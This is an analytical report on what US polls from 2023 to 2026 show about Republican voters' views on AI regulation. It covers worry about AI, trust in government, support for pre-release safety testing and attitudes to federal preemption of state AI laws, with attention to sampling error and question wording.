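# What polls show about Republican voters' views on AI regulation

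## How Republican opinion on AI is measured, and how worried Republicans are

Since 2023, US pollsters have regularly asked Republican voters how they feel about artificial intelligence (AI) and what the government should do about it. President Donald Trump's administration favours light regulation, but many Republican voters want rules. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 77% of them put protecting the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 83% of Democrats. It is less clear how real this difference between voters and leaders is, and whether it loses anyone votes.

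Much of the political argument is about preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. For AI, it means a federal bar on states making or enforcing their own rules. The tech right, a loose group of technology investors, executives and officials allied with Trump, wants to build AI fast and with few rules of any kind.

### What a figure for "Republicans" contains

Pollsters usually ask people whether they consider themselves Republican, Democrat, independent or something else, then ask the independents which party they lean towards. Firms differ in how they classify these leaners. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, counts them with the party, and *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) uses the combined groups throughout. AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC,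 a research institute at the University of Chicago, also counts leaners with the party. YouGov (2026), an online polling company, reports independents, including leaners, as a separate group.

Trump voters, meaning people who say they voted for him in 2024, overlap with Republicans but are a different group. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which argues for AI safeguards, 94% of Republicans who had voted in 2024 said they chose Trump, as did 50% of independents (AIPI, 2026). A figure for Trump voters therefore includes many independents, whom a strict count of Republicans leaves out. Results can also depend on whether a pollster interviews all adults, only registered voters, or "likely voters", the people it expects to vote.

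Pew and AP-NORC use probability panels, which are standing groups of survey respondents. They recruit members by random sampling, usually of home addresses, so that nearly every adult has some chance of selection. Most people they invite decline. For AP-NORC's July 2026 poll, 24.9% of sampled households had joined the panel and 29.7% of the invited panel members completed the survey, for an overall response rate of 7.4%. For its April 2026 poll, Fox News randomly drew 1,001 registered voters from a national voter file and reached them by landline, mobile phone or text message. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, whose members signed up online themselves.

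All of these pollsters then weight the answers. If people without a degree make up 60% of the population but only 50% of the sample, each of them counts as 1.2 people. Weighting matters much more for an opt-in panel, because its members aren't recruited at random. For a survey on technology in February and March 2026, YouGov weighted by gender, age, race, education, voter registration, past votes and the party people had named around November 2024. Such weighting can get the share of Republicans right, but Republicans who join online panels may still differ from those who don't in ways that neither the weighting nor the margin of error accounts for.

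Many polls on AI rules are commissioned polls, meaning that an organisation with a position on the question paid for them. For example, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) covers 750 Republican voters, excluding leaners, and its sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI safeguards. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) comes from a progressive advocacy group and covers 2,257 likely voters from web panels, weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Such polls can use ordinary sampling methods, but the sponsor controls which questions to ask, how to word them, and which results to publish.

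### How large a party gap a poll can detect

AP-NORC's September 2026 poll interviewed 2,140 adults, of whom 669 were Republicans, including leaners. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the standard error of a percentage is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is largest when opinion splits evenly, where *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the range that covers 95% of such samples:

1.96 × √(0.25/669) ≈ 0.038, or ±3.8 points

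AP-NORC reports a margin of error of ±4.7 percentage points for its 669 Republicans, compared with ±3.8 for a simple random sample of that size. The difference comes from weighting. When some respondents count for more than others, random variation in their answers has a larger effect on the result. The design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance, is (4.7/3.8)², or about 1.5. Weights would produce a factor of that size if half the respondents counted as 1.7 people each and the other half as 0.3. The estimates are about as precise as they would be with roughly 435 equally weighted Republicans.

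Comparing the parties adds a second source of error, because the poll's sample of 1,066 Democrats, including leaners, has its own margin of ±4.3 points. The margin on the difference between the two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, √(4.7² + 4.3²) ≈ 6.4 points. A measured gap smaller than about six points is therefore compatible with no true gap. A true gap would need to be about nine points to have a four-in-five chance of showing up as statistically significant.

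This poll was large for AP-NORC, whose July 2026 poll had only 379 Republicans (margin of error ±6.0 points) and 530 Democrats (±5.4). A party gap in the July poll had to exceed eight points to be distinguishable from chance. Many of the small partisan differences that pollsters mention fall below these thresholds.

### Worry since 2021

Pew has the longest series with figures by party. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Anderson and Bishop report that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, including those who lean toward each party, chose "more concerned than excited". The Republican share had fallen from 59% in 2023, while the Democratic share had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) notes that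 Republicans were more worried than Democrats by about 15 points in the earlier surveys.

Sampling error can't easily explain a 9-point fall. Pew interviewed 5,023 adults in June 2025. If two in five were Republicans or leaned Republican, and the design effect was 1.5, the margin of error for that group would be ±2.7 points, and the margin for a change between two such surveys would be about ±4 points. The 2021 result is slightly harder to compare with later ones, because that year's question began by explaining what AI programs do (Pew Research Center 2026, footnote). The change of wording probably mattered little, since the share of all adults who were mainly concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, and jumped only in 2023, to 52%.

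The total has stayed near that level. It was again 52% in June 2026, as *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports, breaking the figure down by age but not by party. Among adults under 30, it rose from 47% to 55% in a year, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 52% to 47%. Views in the two parties could also have diverged without changing the total much.

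The closest substitute for a 2026 party breakdown is a June 2026 poll of 1,033 registered voters by Narrative Strategies, a communications firm. It asked whether people felt more excited or more afraid about AI, and 36% in each party felt more afraid. More Republicans than Democrats felt mainly excited (34% to 26%), but that gap is about as large as chance could produce in a sample of that size. The wording differs from Pew's, and "afraid" is stronger than "concerned", but Pew also found the parties level a year earlier.

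YouGov (2025) found that the share of all adults expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, while Pew's measure hardly moved. The share worried that AI would cause the end of the human race rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* tracks this worry over a longer period, by ideology rather than party. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

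YouGov's polls also show less concern among Republicans than among Democrats, though conservatives and Republicans are not the same people. In February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were concerned that AI or another technology would end the human race. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

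### Whether a party gap has reopened

Another wide gap appeared the same month, when AP-NORC asked whether AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 54% of Republicans said too quickly, compared with 76% of Democrats. This 22-point difference is more than three times what chance could explain. If a gap has reopened since Pew found the parties equally worried, it has reversed, and Democrats are now the more worried party.

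Part of the contrast surely lies in the questions. Pew asks how people feel about AI in daily life, while a question on pace is about a national undertaking. A person can be uneasy about AI and still want the country to move quickly, and Republicans have more reason than Democrats to answer that way. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans (with leaners) called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats.

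AP-NORC's questions on the government's priorities for AI fit this reading. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control and protecting US workers were extremely or very important, and Labow reports similar shares in the two parties on both aims and on promoting innovation. The parties diverged on competition with other countries and on environmental harm. Views on either issue could easily affect a person's answer about pace without being closely tied to how anxious they are. The environmental split isn't specific to AI. YouGov found 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans concerned about technology's effect on the environment, while Republicans were more concerned about its effect on moral values (75% to 63%).

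Other polls from 2025 also suggest that the choice of question matters. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), found Democrats more likely than Republicans to expect AI to hurt the economy (38% to 32%) and themselves (30% to 23%). These differences are small, but Pew found no difference in concern that year. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which also surveys a probability panel, found that 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative impact. The sample included 654 Democrats and 510 Republicans, so the 7-point gap is borderline statistically significant.

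| Answer | Pollster and date | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew, June 2025 (Anderson and Bishop) | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| AI's impact will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March 2026 | 38% | 45% | 7 |
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, May 2026 | 68% | 77% | 9 |
| Pessimistic about long-term effects | YouGov, May 2026 | 46% | 59% | 13 |
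| More afraid than excited | Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | 36% | 36% | 0 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 29% | 53% | 24 |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | 54% | 76% | 22 |

The May 2026 result on pace is hard to explain by question wording alone. YouGov asked nearly the same question as AP-NORC but found a partisan gap of 9 points instead of 22. Democrats answered almost identically in the two polls (77% and 76% said "too fast"), so the difference comes from Republicans, 68% of whom said "too fast" in YouGov's May poll and 54% in AP-NORC's September poll.

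AP-NORC counts leaners (independents who lean Republican) as Republicans and YouGov does not, but that can't explain much of the difference between their results. If leaners made up a third of AP-NORC's Republican group and the rest answered like YouGov's Republicans, only about 26% of the leaners could have said "too fast", compared with 69% of YouGov's independents. The other possible explanations are the type of panel, the details of wording, and the four months of news between the polls.

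Other polls find a broadly similar level of concern but don't settle the size of the partisan gap. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of all adults in February thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an early 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was advancing too quickly, with Democrats more likely than Republicans to say so.

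The gap between the parties may therefore have really widened during 2026, as the two largest gaps in the table are also the two latest. The best evidence for this is YouGov's comparison on human extinction, which shows liberals and conservatives moving apart since 2023. The best evidence against a general divergence is the June 2026 result on fear, where the parties were level. Democratic worry has probably risen faster, and questions about pace and the seriousness of risks probably show the difference more than questions about feelings do. Many Republicans are still worried. More than half told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and in the May poll Republicans were only 9 points behind Democrats in saying so.

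### Trust in the government to regulate AI

Democrats now trust the US government to regulate AI less than Republicans do, a reversal from 2024. That year, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Gottfried and colleagues found that by February 2026 the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats (both groups include leaners). Among all adults, it rose only from 62% to 67%.

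An obvious explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party holds the White House. Both shifts fit this explanation, since Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Trump in 2026. A Pew survey from March 2025, about two months after Trump took office, fits too. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats in that survey trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats trusted the European Union (54%) than the United States, while only a third of Republicans trusted the EU. YouGov's survey of early 2026 found a similar gap on a question that wasn't about AI, with 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusting the US government to use technology responsibly. Fox News found that 63% of voters doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that had barely changed since 2023. That is roughly what one would expect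 if the parties had swapped positions while the total stayed the same.

The explanation is incomplete, though. Democrats moved 20 points and Republicans 9, and six in ten Republicans still doubt the government on this even though their party holds the White House. In June 2026, CBS News also found Republicans divided over whether government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, while most Democrats and independents thought it would not.

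Republicans have also become more confident in AI companies relative to Democrats, which is harder to explain because voters don't elect companies. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%, Gottfried and colleagues report. This relative shift of 13 points was in the same direction as the 29-point shift on the government. Voters may now associate the companies with Trump, whose allies include many technology executives. Or Republicans may have warmed to AI itself, since YouGov's February 2026 poll found them more likely than Democrats or independents to trust it.

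These surveys can't separate the possible causes. Pew has asked its confidence question under only one Democratic and one Republican president, so there is no second change of party to compare. AI and policy also changed between the two readings. A Democrat who wants strict rules has a policy reason to doubt an administration that favours light ones, whatever the president's party. A Republican who is confident that the government will regulate "effectively" may mean few rules or strict ones. Party membership shifts as well, so the "Republicans" surveyed in 2024 and 2026 do not represent exactly the same group of people. Following the same respondents through a change of president would deal with that last problem, and an experiment that varied which party's administration would write the rules could isolate the effect of party.

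## Which AI rules Republican voters support

Six in ten Republicans doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, but about as many want it to regulate more. Support is even higher for specific rules, such as safety tests before a company releases a new system, although few pollsters mention what such rules might cost.

### Regulation in general

In a 2024 Pew survey, conducted before Trump's second term, 58% of adults said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI, and 21% said it had gone too far (cited in Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 2026). The share of adults who think the government isn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

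The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best comparison between the parties because it covers two waves of the same survey. Respondents said whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 53% of Republicans (including leaners) and 77% of Democrats answered "too little", and in June and July the shares were 58% and 80%. With about 510 Republicans in each wave and a design effect of 1.67, chance could produce a change of almost 8 points between two independent samples. More than nine in ten respondents took part in both waves, which makes the comparison more precise, but the 5-point rise among Republicans is still weak evidence of a shift.

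Few Republicans want less regulation. In the summer wave, 9% said the government had done too much and 31% said it had done about the right amount, so most Republican voters either want more rules or are content with the current ones. Many people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's first wave included 84 respondents, from all parties, who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country. Of these, 43% said the government had done too little and 4% said it had done too much.

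Republican support was slightly above 60% in three polls from September and October 2026. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) summarises the first, which SSRS conducted for CNN. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) gives results by party for the second, an Ipsos poll of registered voters for Reuters. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, reports the third in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, Fox News (2026) asked registered voters whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first.

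| Answer | Poll and date | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March 2026 | 53% | 77% | 24 |
| Public interest before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 77% | 83% | 6 |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 58% | 80% | 22 |
| Federal government has not done enough | CNN/SSRS, Sept. 2026 (The Yeshiva World) | 63% | 85% | 22 |
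| Supports stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, Oct. 2026 (International Business Times) | 61% | 80% | 19 |
| Wants more regulation | Navigator Research, Oct. 2026 | 61% | 74% | 13 |

The autumn polls all found that about six in ten Republicans wanted more regulation, even though the pollsters worded their questions differently and one had a progressive agenda. That agreement is more informative than the rise from 53% to just over 60%, which may reflect different questions and samples rather than a trend.

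The party gap is widest on questions about what the government has already done, probably because the answers, like those on trust in the government, depend partly on who is president. But a Republican who says "too little" isn't necessarily blaming Trump. In the first wave of its survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done better or worse at regulating AI. Among Republicans, 8% said better and 68% said worse.

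Support for "more" or "stricter" rules also doesn't show how strict voters want them to be. In a May 2026 survey, only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide (*Poll*, 2026). About three in four wanted it either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles for companies to work out. Broad principles could mean fairly light regulation, so the combined figure doesn't show that a majority wanted strict rules.

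Trump voters in that survey split evenly, 42% to 42%, on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. More than two-thirds of those who saw more benefits than risks did not choose the option of keeping the government out, even if everyone who chose it was in that group.

### Safety testing before release

In May 2026, ARI asked 750 Republican voters (excluding leaners) which form of oversight they preferred for advanced AI. Of these, 71% chose independent security testing required by law, 17% chose voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% chose release without any testing standards. The question did not mention possible drawbacks of mandatory testing, such as cost or delay. It also had no "not sure" option, which up to 17% of respondents chose on other questions in the survey. But undecided respondents alone could not explain mandatory testing's 54-point lead over voluntary testing.

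ARI's most favourable results on federal testing are harder to interpret because some of the support is probably for Trump rather than for testing. In the same survey, 77% supported a plan to let the federal government test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release, but the question began by telling respondents that Trump was considering it. Few voters have a settled view on AI testing, so Republicans who trust Trump can take his interest as a sign that the plan is sensible, and others may support it out of loyalty.

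Large majorities also supported rules when the question didn't mention Trump. ARI found that 85% supported independent audits, and 81% said the government should be able to delay a release if national security experts found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. But respondents had already read that Trump wanted some safeguards on AI, so his influence may have carried over. ARI could have measured this effect directly by leaving his name out for a random half of the sample.

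Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* presents the results as agreement with Trump's statements. ARI had written to the White House that week recommending mandatory testing, so it had a reason to show Trump that his voters would follow him.

The AI Policy Institute also campaigns for safeguards, but it found less support when it polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. Republican support was 13 points lower than ARI found for the plan it linked to Trump. The question, as reported, didn't mention Trump, which may explain part of the difference, but a "formal review process" also sounds more bureaucratic than a test for national security risks. Trump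 had by then signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily, so a mandatory review would have gone further than his policy.

Framing can strongly affect answers to questions about other countries. Fox News found in May 2026 that six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries. That same month, 77% of ARI's Republican respondents supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, after reading that he could "force them to agree to American rules". The two views are compatible, but ARI's result is weak evidence of how many Republicans would support international cooperation on other terms.

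In a November 2025 Demand Progress poll question that didn't mention Trump, 82% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats said developers should have to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models. Only 9% of Republicans preferred to let developers decide whether their models were safe enough. This alternative was unattractive because 58% of Republicans had said earlier in the survey that they didn't trust AI companies to prioritise safety.

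### Support when pollsters mention costs

For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels in July and August 2025. In the 20-minute survey, respondents read a proposal to require tests for new AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example on loans, jobs or medical coverage. A program that failed could not go into general use. Respondents then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it before giving their own verdict.

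Most Republicans (65%) were convinced by the objection that testing would hurt innovation and raise costs, which businesses would pass on to consumers, and 73% by the objection that federal bureaucrats could build their own bias into the tests. Yet after hearing these objections, 84% of Republicans favoured the proposal, compared with 81% of Democrats.

The other proposals got similar results:

| Proposal | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
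|---|---|---|
| Government audits of AI programs already in use | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government on request | 77% | 76% |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) | 83% | 81% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 83% | 78% |

Republicans and Democrats supported the tests about equally, though they differ by about 20 points on regulation in general. This is probably partly because people can judge a proposal without judging the record of the party in power. But the survey may also have raised support. It began with a list of harms from AI, nearly everyone had to take a side, and the final question repeated what the tests would achieve without repeating the objections. It also described the costs vaguely. Respondents might be less supportive if they knew that a test would add a specific amount to a bill or delay a useful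 medical tool by a year.

In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll of 1,202 adults, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. These figures are for all adults, but they limit how many Republicans could have objected. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample and every opponent was a Republican, 30% of Republicans would have opposed the standards. In the same poll, 91% said it was very or somewhat important to establish guardrails for AI, though "guardrails" could mean almost any policy.

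Competition with China may matter more to Republicans when they weigh AI rules. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81% of respondents put safety before innovation, and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. The poll didn't establish whether they would give up safety or staying ahead of China if they had to choose.

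A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, and two in ten chose rapid development. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development, but a majority of Republicans chose careful development.

### Child safety

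Republicans are probably more united on protecting children than on regulation in general. In May 2025, Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, published a poll of 1,022 voters conducted with the polling firm Echelon Insights. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 95% of Republicans were concerned about children seeing highly sexualised AI-generated content. But people can be concerned without supporting a rule, and almost nobody would say they were unconcerned.

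On a question closer to policy, 86% of all voters preferred an approach that focused on protecting children and teenagers from dangers online, and 7% preferred one that generally avoided regulation in pursuit of growth and innovation. If a third of the voters were Republicans, and everyone who didn't choose protection was a Republican, 58% of Republicans would still have chosen protection, which equals the share of Republicans who told Annenberg a year later that the government had done too little. The true figure is almost certainly well above this minimum.

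The question offered an easy trade-off, because "growth and innovation" is a remote benefit compared with a child's safety. It also described approaches rather than laws. Requiring every adult to prove their age before using a chatbot would protect some children but reduce everyone else's privacy, and support for that could be much lower. Privacy is the only area that worries Republicans more than children's safety. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Republicans expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, compared with 57% for children's safety online and 50% for jobs.

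### Limits on data centres

Not every restriction on AI has majority support among Republicans. In the October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 43% of Republicans supported limits on building data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Support was 69% among Democrats and 55% among independents, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll.

Republicans are less welcoming of data centres near them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of Republicans opposing new data centres in their own area rose from 39% in February and March to 54% in June and July, far more than chance could explain. Some evidently want the country to keep building data centres, but elsewhere. Most Republicans also consider it important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and a general limit on building would conflict with that goal.

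### Whether Republicans oppose regulation on principle

In a November 2025 Demand Progress poll, 62% of Republicans were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little, and 24% that it would regulate AI too much. Their answers about business as a whole were nearly the reverse, with 25% more worried about too little regulation and 61% about too much. Most Democrats were more worried about too little regulation of both business (65%) and AI (71%).

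Some Republicans must therefore have treated AI as an exception. Since 62% and 61% add up to 123%, at least 23% of Republicans feared both too little regulation of AI and too much regulation of business. The overlap could be as high as 61%.

The order of the questions may have made the contrast larger. Just before the AI question, pollsters asked whether large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, and 74% of Republicans said they did. That would have reminded them of the companies' power. But the question on business came right after the AI question, and most Republicans still gave the traditional conservative answer.

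Distrust of the companies is also a plausible reason for the exception, since a Republican who fears both Big Tech and big government may accept more government power to restrain the companies. ARI found that 82% of Republicans agreed that "Big Tech" companies should not be allowed to police themselves. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that Republicans were split in June 2026 on whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. Very conservative voters considered big government the greater threat by 11 points. Among all voters, the share naming Big Tech had risen from 35% in 2019 to 52%.

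Republicans may not see AI as differently from other industries as the paired questions suggest. Demand Progress compared AI only with business as a whole, and people who dislike regulation in general often accept it for particular products, such as medicines. If Republicans also feared too little regulation of drug companies or banks, their answers on AI would reflect the difference between asking about one industry and asking about business in general. Asking the same question about several industries would show how much of the difference is specific to AI.

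## What Republican voters say about blocking state AI laws

Most Republican voters want more AI regulation, but that doesn't show whether they want Washington or the states to write it. Since May 2025, Republican leaders have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. When pollsters describe this policy plainly, more Republicans oppose it than support it. But many have no opinion, and the result can reverse when the question names the parties or offers a national standard in place of state laws.

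### Attempts at preemption since May 2025

On 22 May 2025, the House passed Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senators then softened the moratorium so that states could still regulate AI but would lose access to federal money for broadband and AI if they did, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision altogether. The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones, which is unusual when Congress preempts state law (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

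In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise showed interest in adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An order can't void a state law by itself, so this one directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the commerce secretary to identify laws that conflict with the administration's aims, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. The order also limits federal funding for states that have such laws.

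The order leaves some state laws in place, including those on children (Hayes, Schenck and colleagues, 2025, *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*). But a few months later, the White House told Republican lawmakers in Utah that it opposed their AI safety bill. The bill would have required leading AI companies to publish plans for reducing harms to children and the public, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll*.

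Conservative groups disagree about blocking state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, opposes it. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress, supports blocking them temporarily while Congress develops a national framework.

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress an outline for a federal AI law. Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that some critics liked the idea of a single set of rules but found the outline short on detail. By June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had a bill that would block state laws on the development of AI models, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), a press release from a group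 that opposes the bill. Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI laws by September, when Trump was also arguing against comprehensive federal regulation, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026).

### Polls on the moratorium

YouGov asked the plainest question, a few days before the House vote. Its *Policy Support* (2025) covers 15 proposals, including "Banning U.S. states from regulating artificial intelligence for the next 10 years". Among Republicans, excluding leaners, 55% opposed the ban and 21% supported it. The wording didn't mention a bill, a party or a politician, and the poll names no outside sponsor. It included only 346 Republicans, with a margin of error of about ±7 points, so it can't establish that a majority opposed the ban, but the 34-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

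Other questions produced smaller leads, and some produced leads for the other side:

| Poll and date | What the question described | Group | Against blocking states | For blocking states | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 2025 | A ten-year ban on state regulation | Republicans | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| YouGov, May 2025 | The same | Trump voters | 53% | 23% | 23% |
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | A ten-year ban in the budget bill | Republicans | 50% | 31% | 19% |
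| Institute for Family Studies, Nov. 2025 | A ban in a military spending bill | Trump voters | 43% | 25% | 32% |
| Demand Progress, Nov. 2025 | A bill to stop states passing AI laws | Republicans | 47% | 41% | 11% |
| Demand Progress, Nov. 2025 | A ban in the defence bill, with each party's argument | Republicans | 32% | 44% | 25% |

Republican support was 10 points higher in the Common Sense Media poll than in YouGov's, although both took place in May 2025. Some Republicans may have accepted the provision for the sake of the budget bill, which was Trump's main piece of legislation. But the difference is only slightly larger than chance would allow, and one pollster interviewed voters while the other interviewed adult citizens.

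In the same Common Sense Media poll, Republican opposition to the moratorium ranged from 50% to 78%, depending on how persuasively the question was worded. Among Republicans, 78% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That statement began by calling advances in AI exciting but risky, which few people would dispute, and it gave no argument for the other side. When the reason for leaving states alone was that a ban could roll back protections for children, 68% agreed. The 50% figure is the best estimate of what Republicans thought of the provision, while the higher figures mostly show which arguments against it appeal to them.

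The Institute for Family Studies used a more neutral wording in June 2025. It and YouGov asked 763 people who voted in 2024 about "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Of these, 55% were opposed, 18% were in favour and 27% were unsure. Trump voters opposed it by a margin of more than 20 points. The institute had criticised the moratorium, but there is little sign that its sponsorship affected the answers. YouGov had found almost the same result among all adult citizens a month earlier (56%, 18% and 27%).

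The institute counts a September 2025 survey as another poll on preemption, but it is much weaker evidence. Voters had to choose whether Congress should prioritise making chatbots safer for children or advancing and subsidising the AI industry, with preemption as an example of the latter. They chose children's safety by nine to one. Someone who supports preemption could easily choose children's safety over industry subsidies.

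### The defence bill and party labels

In November 2025, the Institute for Family Studies asked voters about "adding a provision to a military spending bill" to stop state regulation of AI. The institute's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports that 57% of voters opposed the provision and 19% favoured it. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, a plurality but not a majority, although the institute's article on the poll says that majorities across parties rejected the idea.

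This question combines two issues, whether to block state laws and whether to use a military bill to do it. Some people dislike unrelated additions to defence bills, whatever the policy. Others might support the provision because they associate the bill with national security or don't want to hold up money for the armed forces. The institute didn't ask about the policy on its own that month, so the size of each effect is unknown. Opposition among Trump voters was 10 points lower than in YouGov's May poll, but the two polls asked different questions at different times, and a fall of about nine points could be due to chance.

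Demand Progress polled on the same dispute a few days later. Its first question on the dispute was about a bill in Congress that would prevent states from passing their own AI laws. Republicans wanted states to be allowed to make such laws by 47% to 41%, a lead small enough to be due to chance. Support for blocking states was much higher than in the other polls, possibly because respondents had just been asked about minimum national safety standards and may have assumed that these would replace the state laws.

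Later in the survey, Demand Progress presented both parties' arguments. It told respondents that Democrats considered preemption unpopular and unrelated to the defence bill, while Republicans considered AI essential for national security and wanted more innovation and growth. Republican voters now preferred their party's argument by 44% to 32%.

Between the two questions, the share of Republicans against blocking state AI laws fell by 15 points, while the share unsure rose from 11% to 25% and the share in favour rose by only 3 points. Learning that their party wanted preemption may have made some Republicans reluctant to oppose it without persuading them that it was a good idea. But the second question also introduced national security, and about a fifth of the sample didn't answer it. To isolate the effect of the party labels, a poll would need to name the parties to a random half of its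 sample and not to the other half.

Demand Progress had no reason to want this result, which makes the Republican answers somewhat more credible than they would be from a group that supported preemption. Its *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet, a New Poll Finds* used the survey to press Democratic leaders to fight preemption, and several questions went only to Democrats.

### What the "unsure" answers imply

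In the November poll by the Institute for Family Studies, more Trump voters were unsure (32%) than supported preemption (25%). If all the unsure voters picked a side, 78% of them would have to pick preemption to produce a tie. That is a large share, but it's possible if Trump and other Republican leaders campaign for preemption. In YouGov's May poll, by contrast, opponents would have outnumbered supporters even if every unsure Republican had backed the ban on state AI laws.

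Many Republicans who took a side held their view only mildly. In YouGov's poll, 28% of Republicans strongly opposed the moratorium and 9% strongly supported it, so nearly two-thirds had a mild opinion or none. Democrats were more certain, with 47% strongly opposed.

The share of unsure answers also depends on how much detail the question includes. It was 11% when Demand Progress offered two statements to choose between, and 24% when YouGov gave a short description of the ban. Some people probably form an opinion from the question, which would help explain why the results vary so much. Republicans lean against a plain ban on state laws, but many of them hold that view weakly and have rarely considered the issue.

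### Polls on a single national standard

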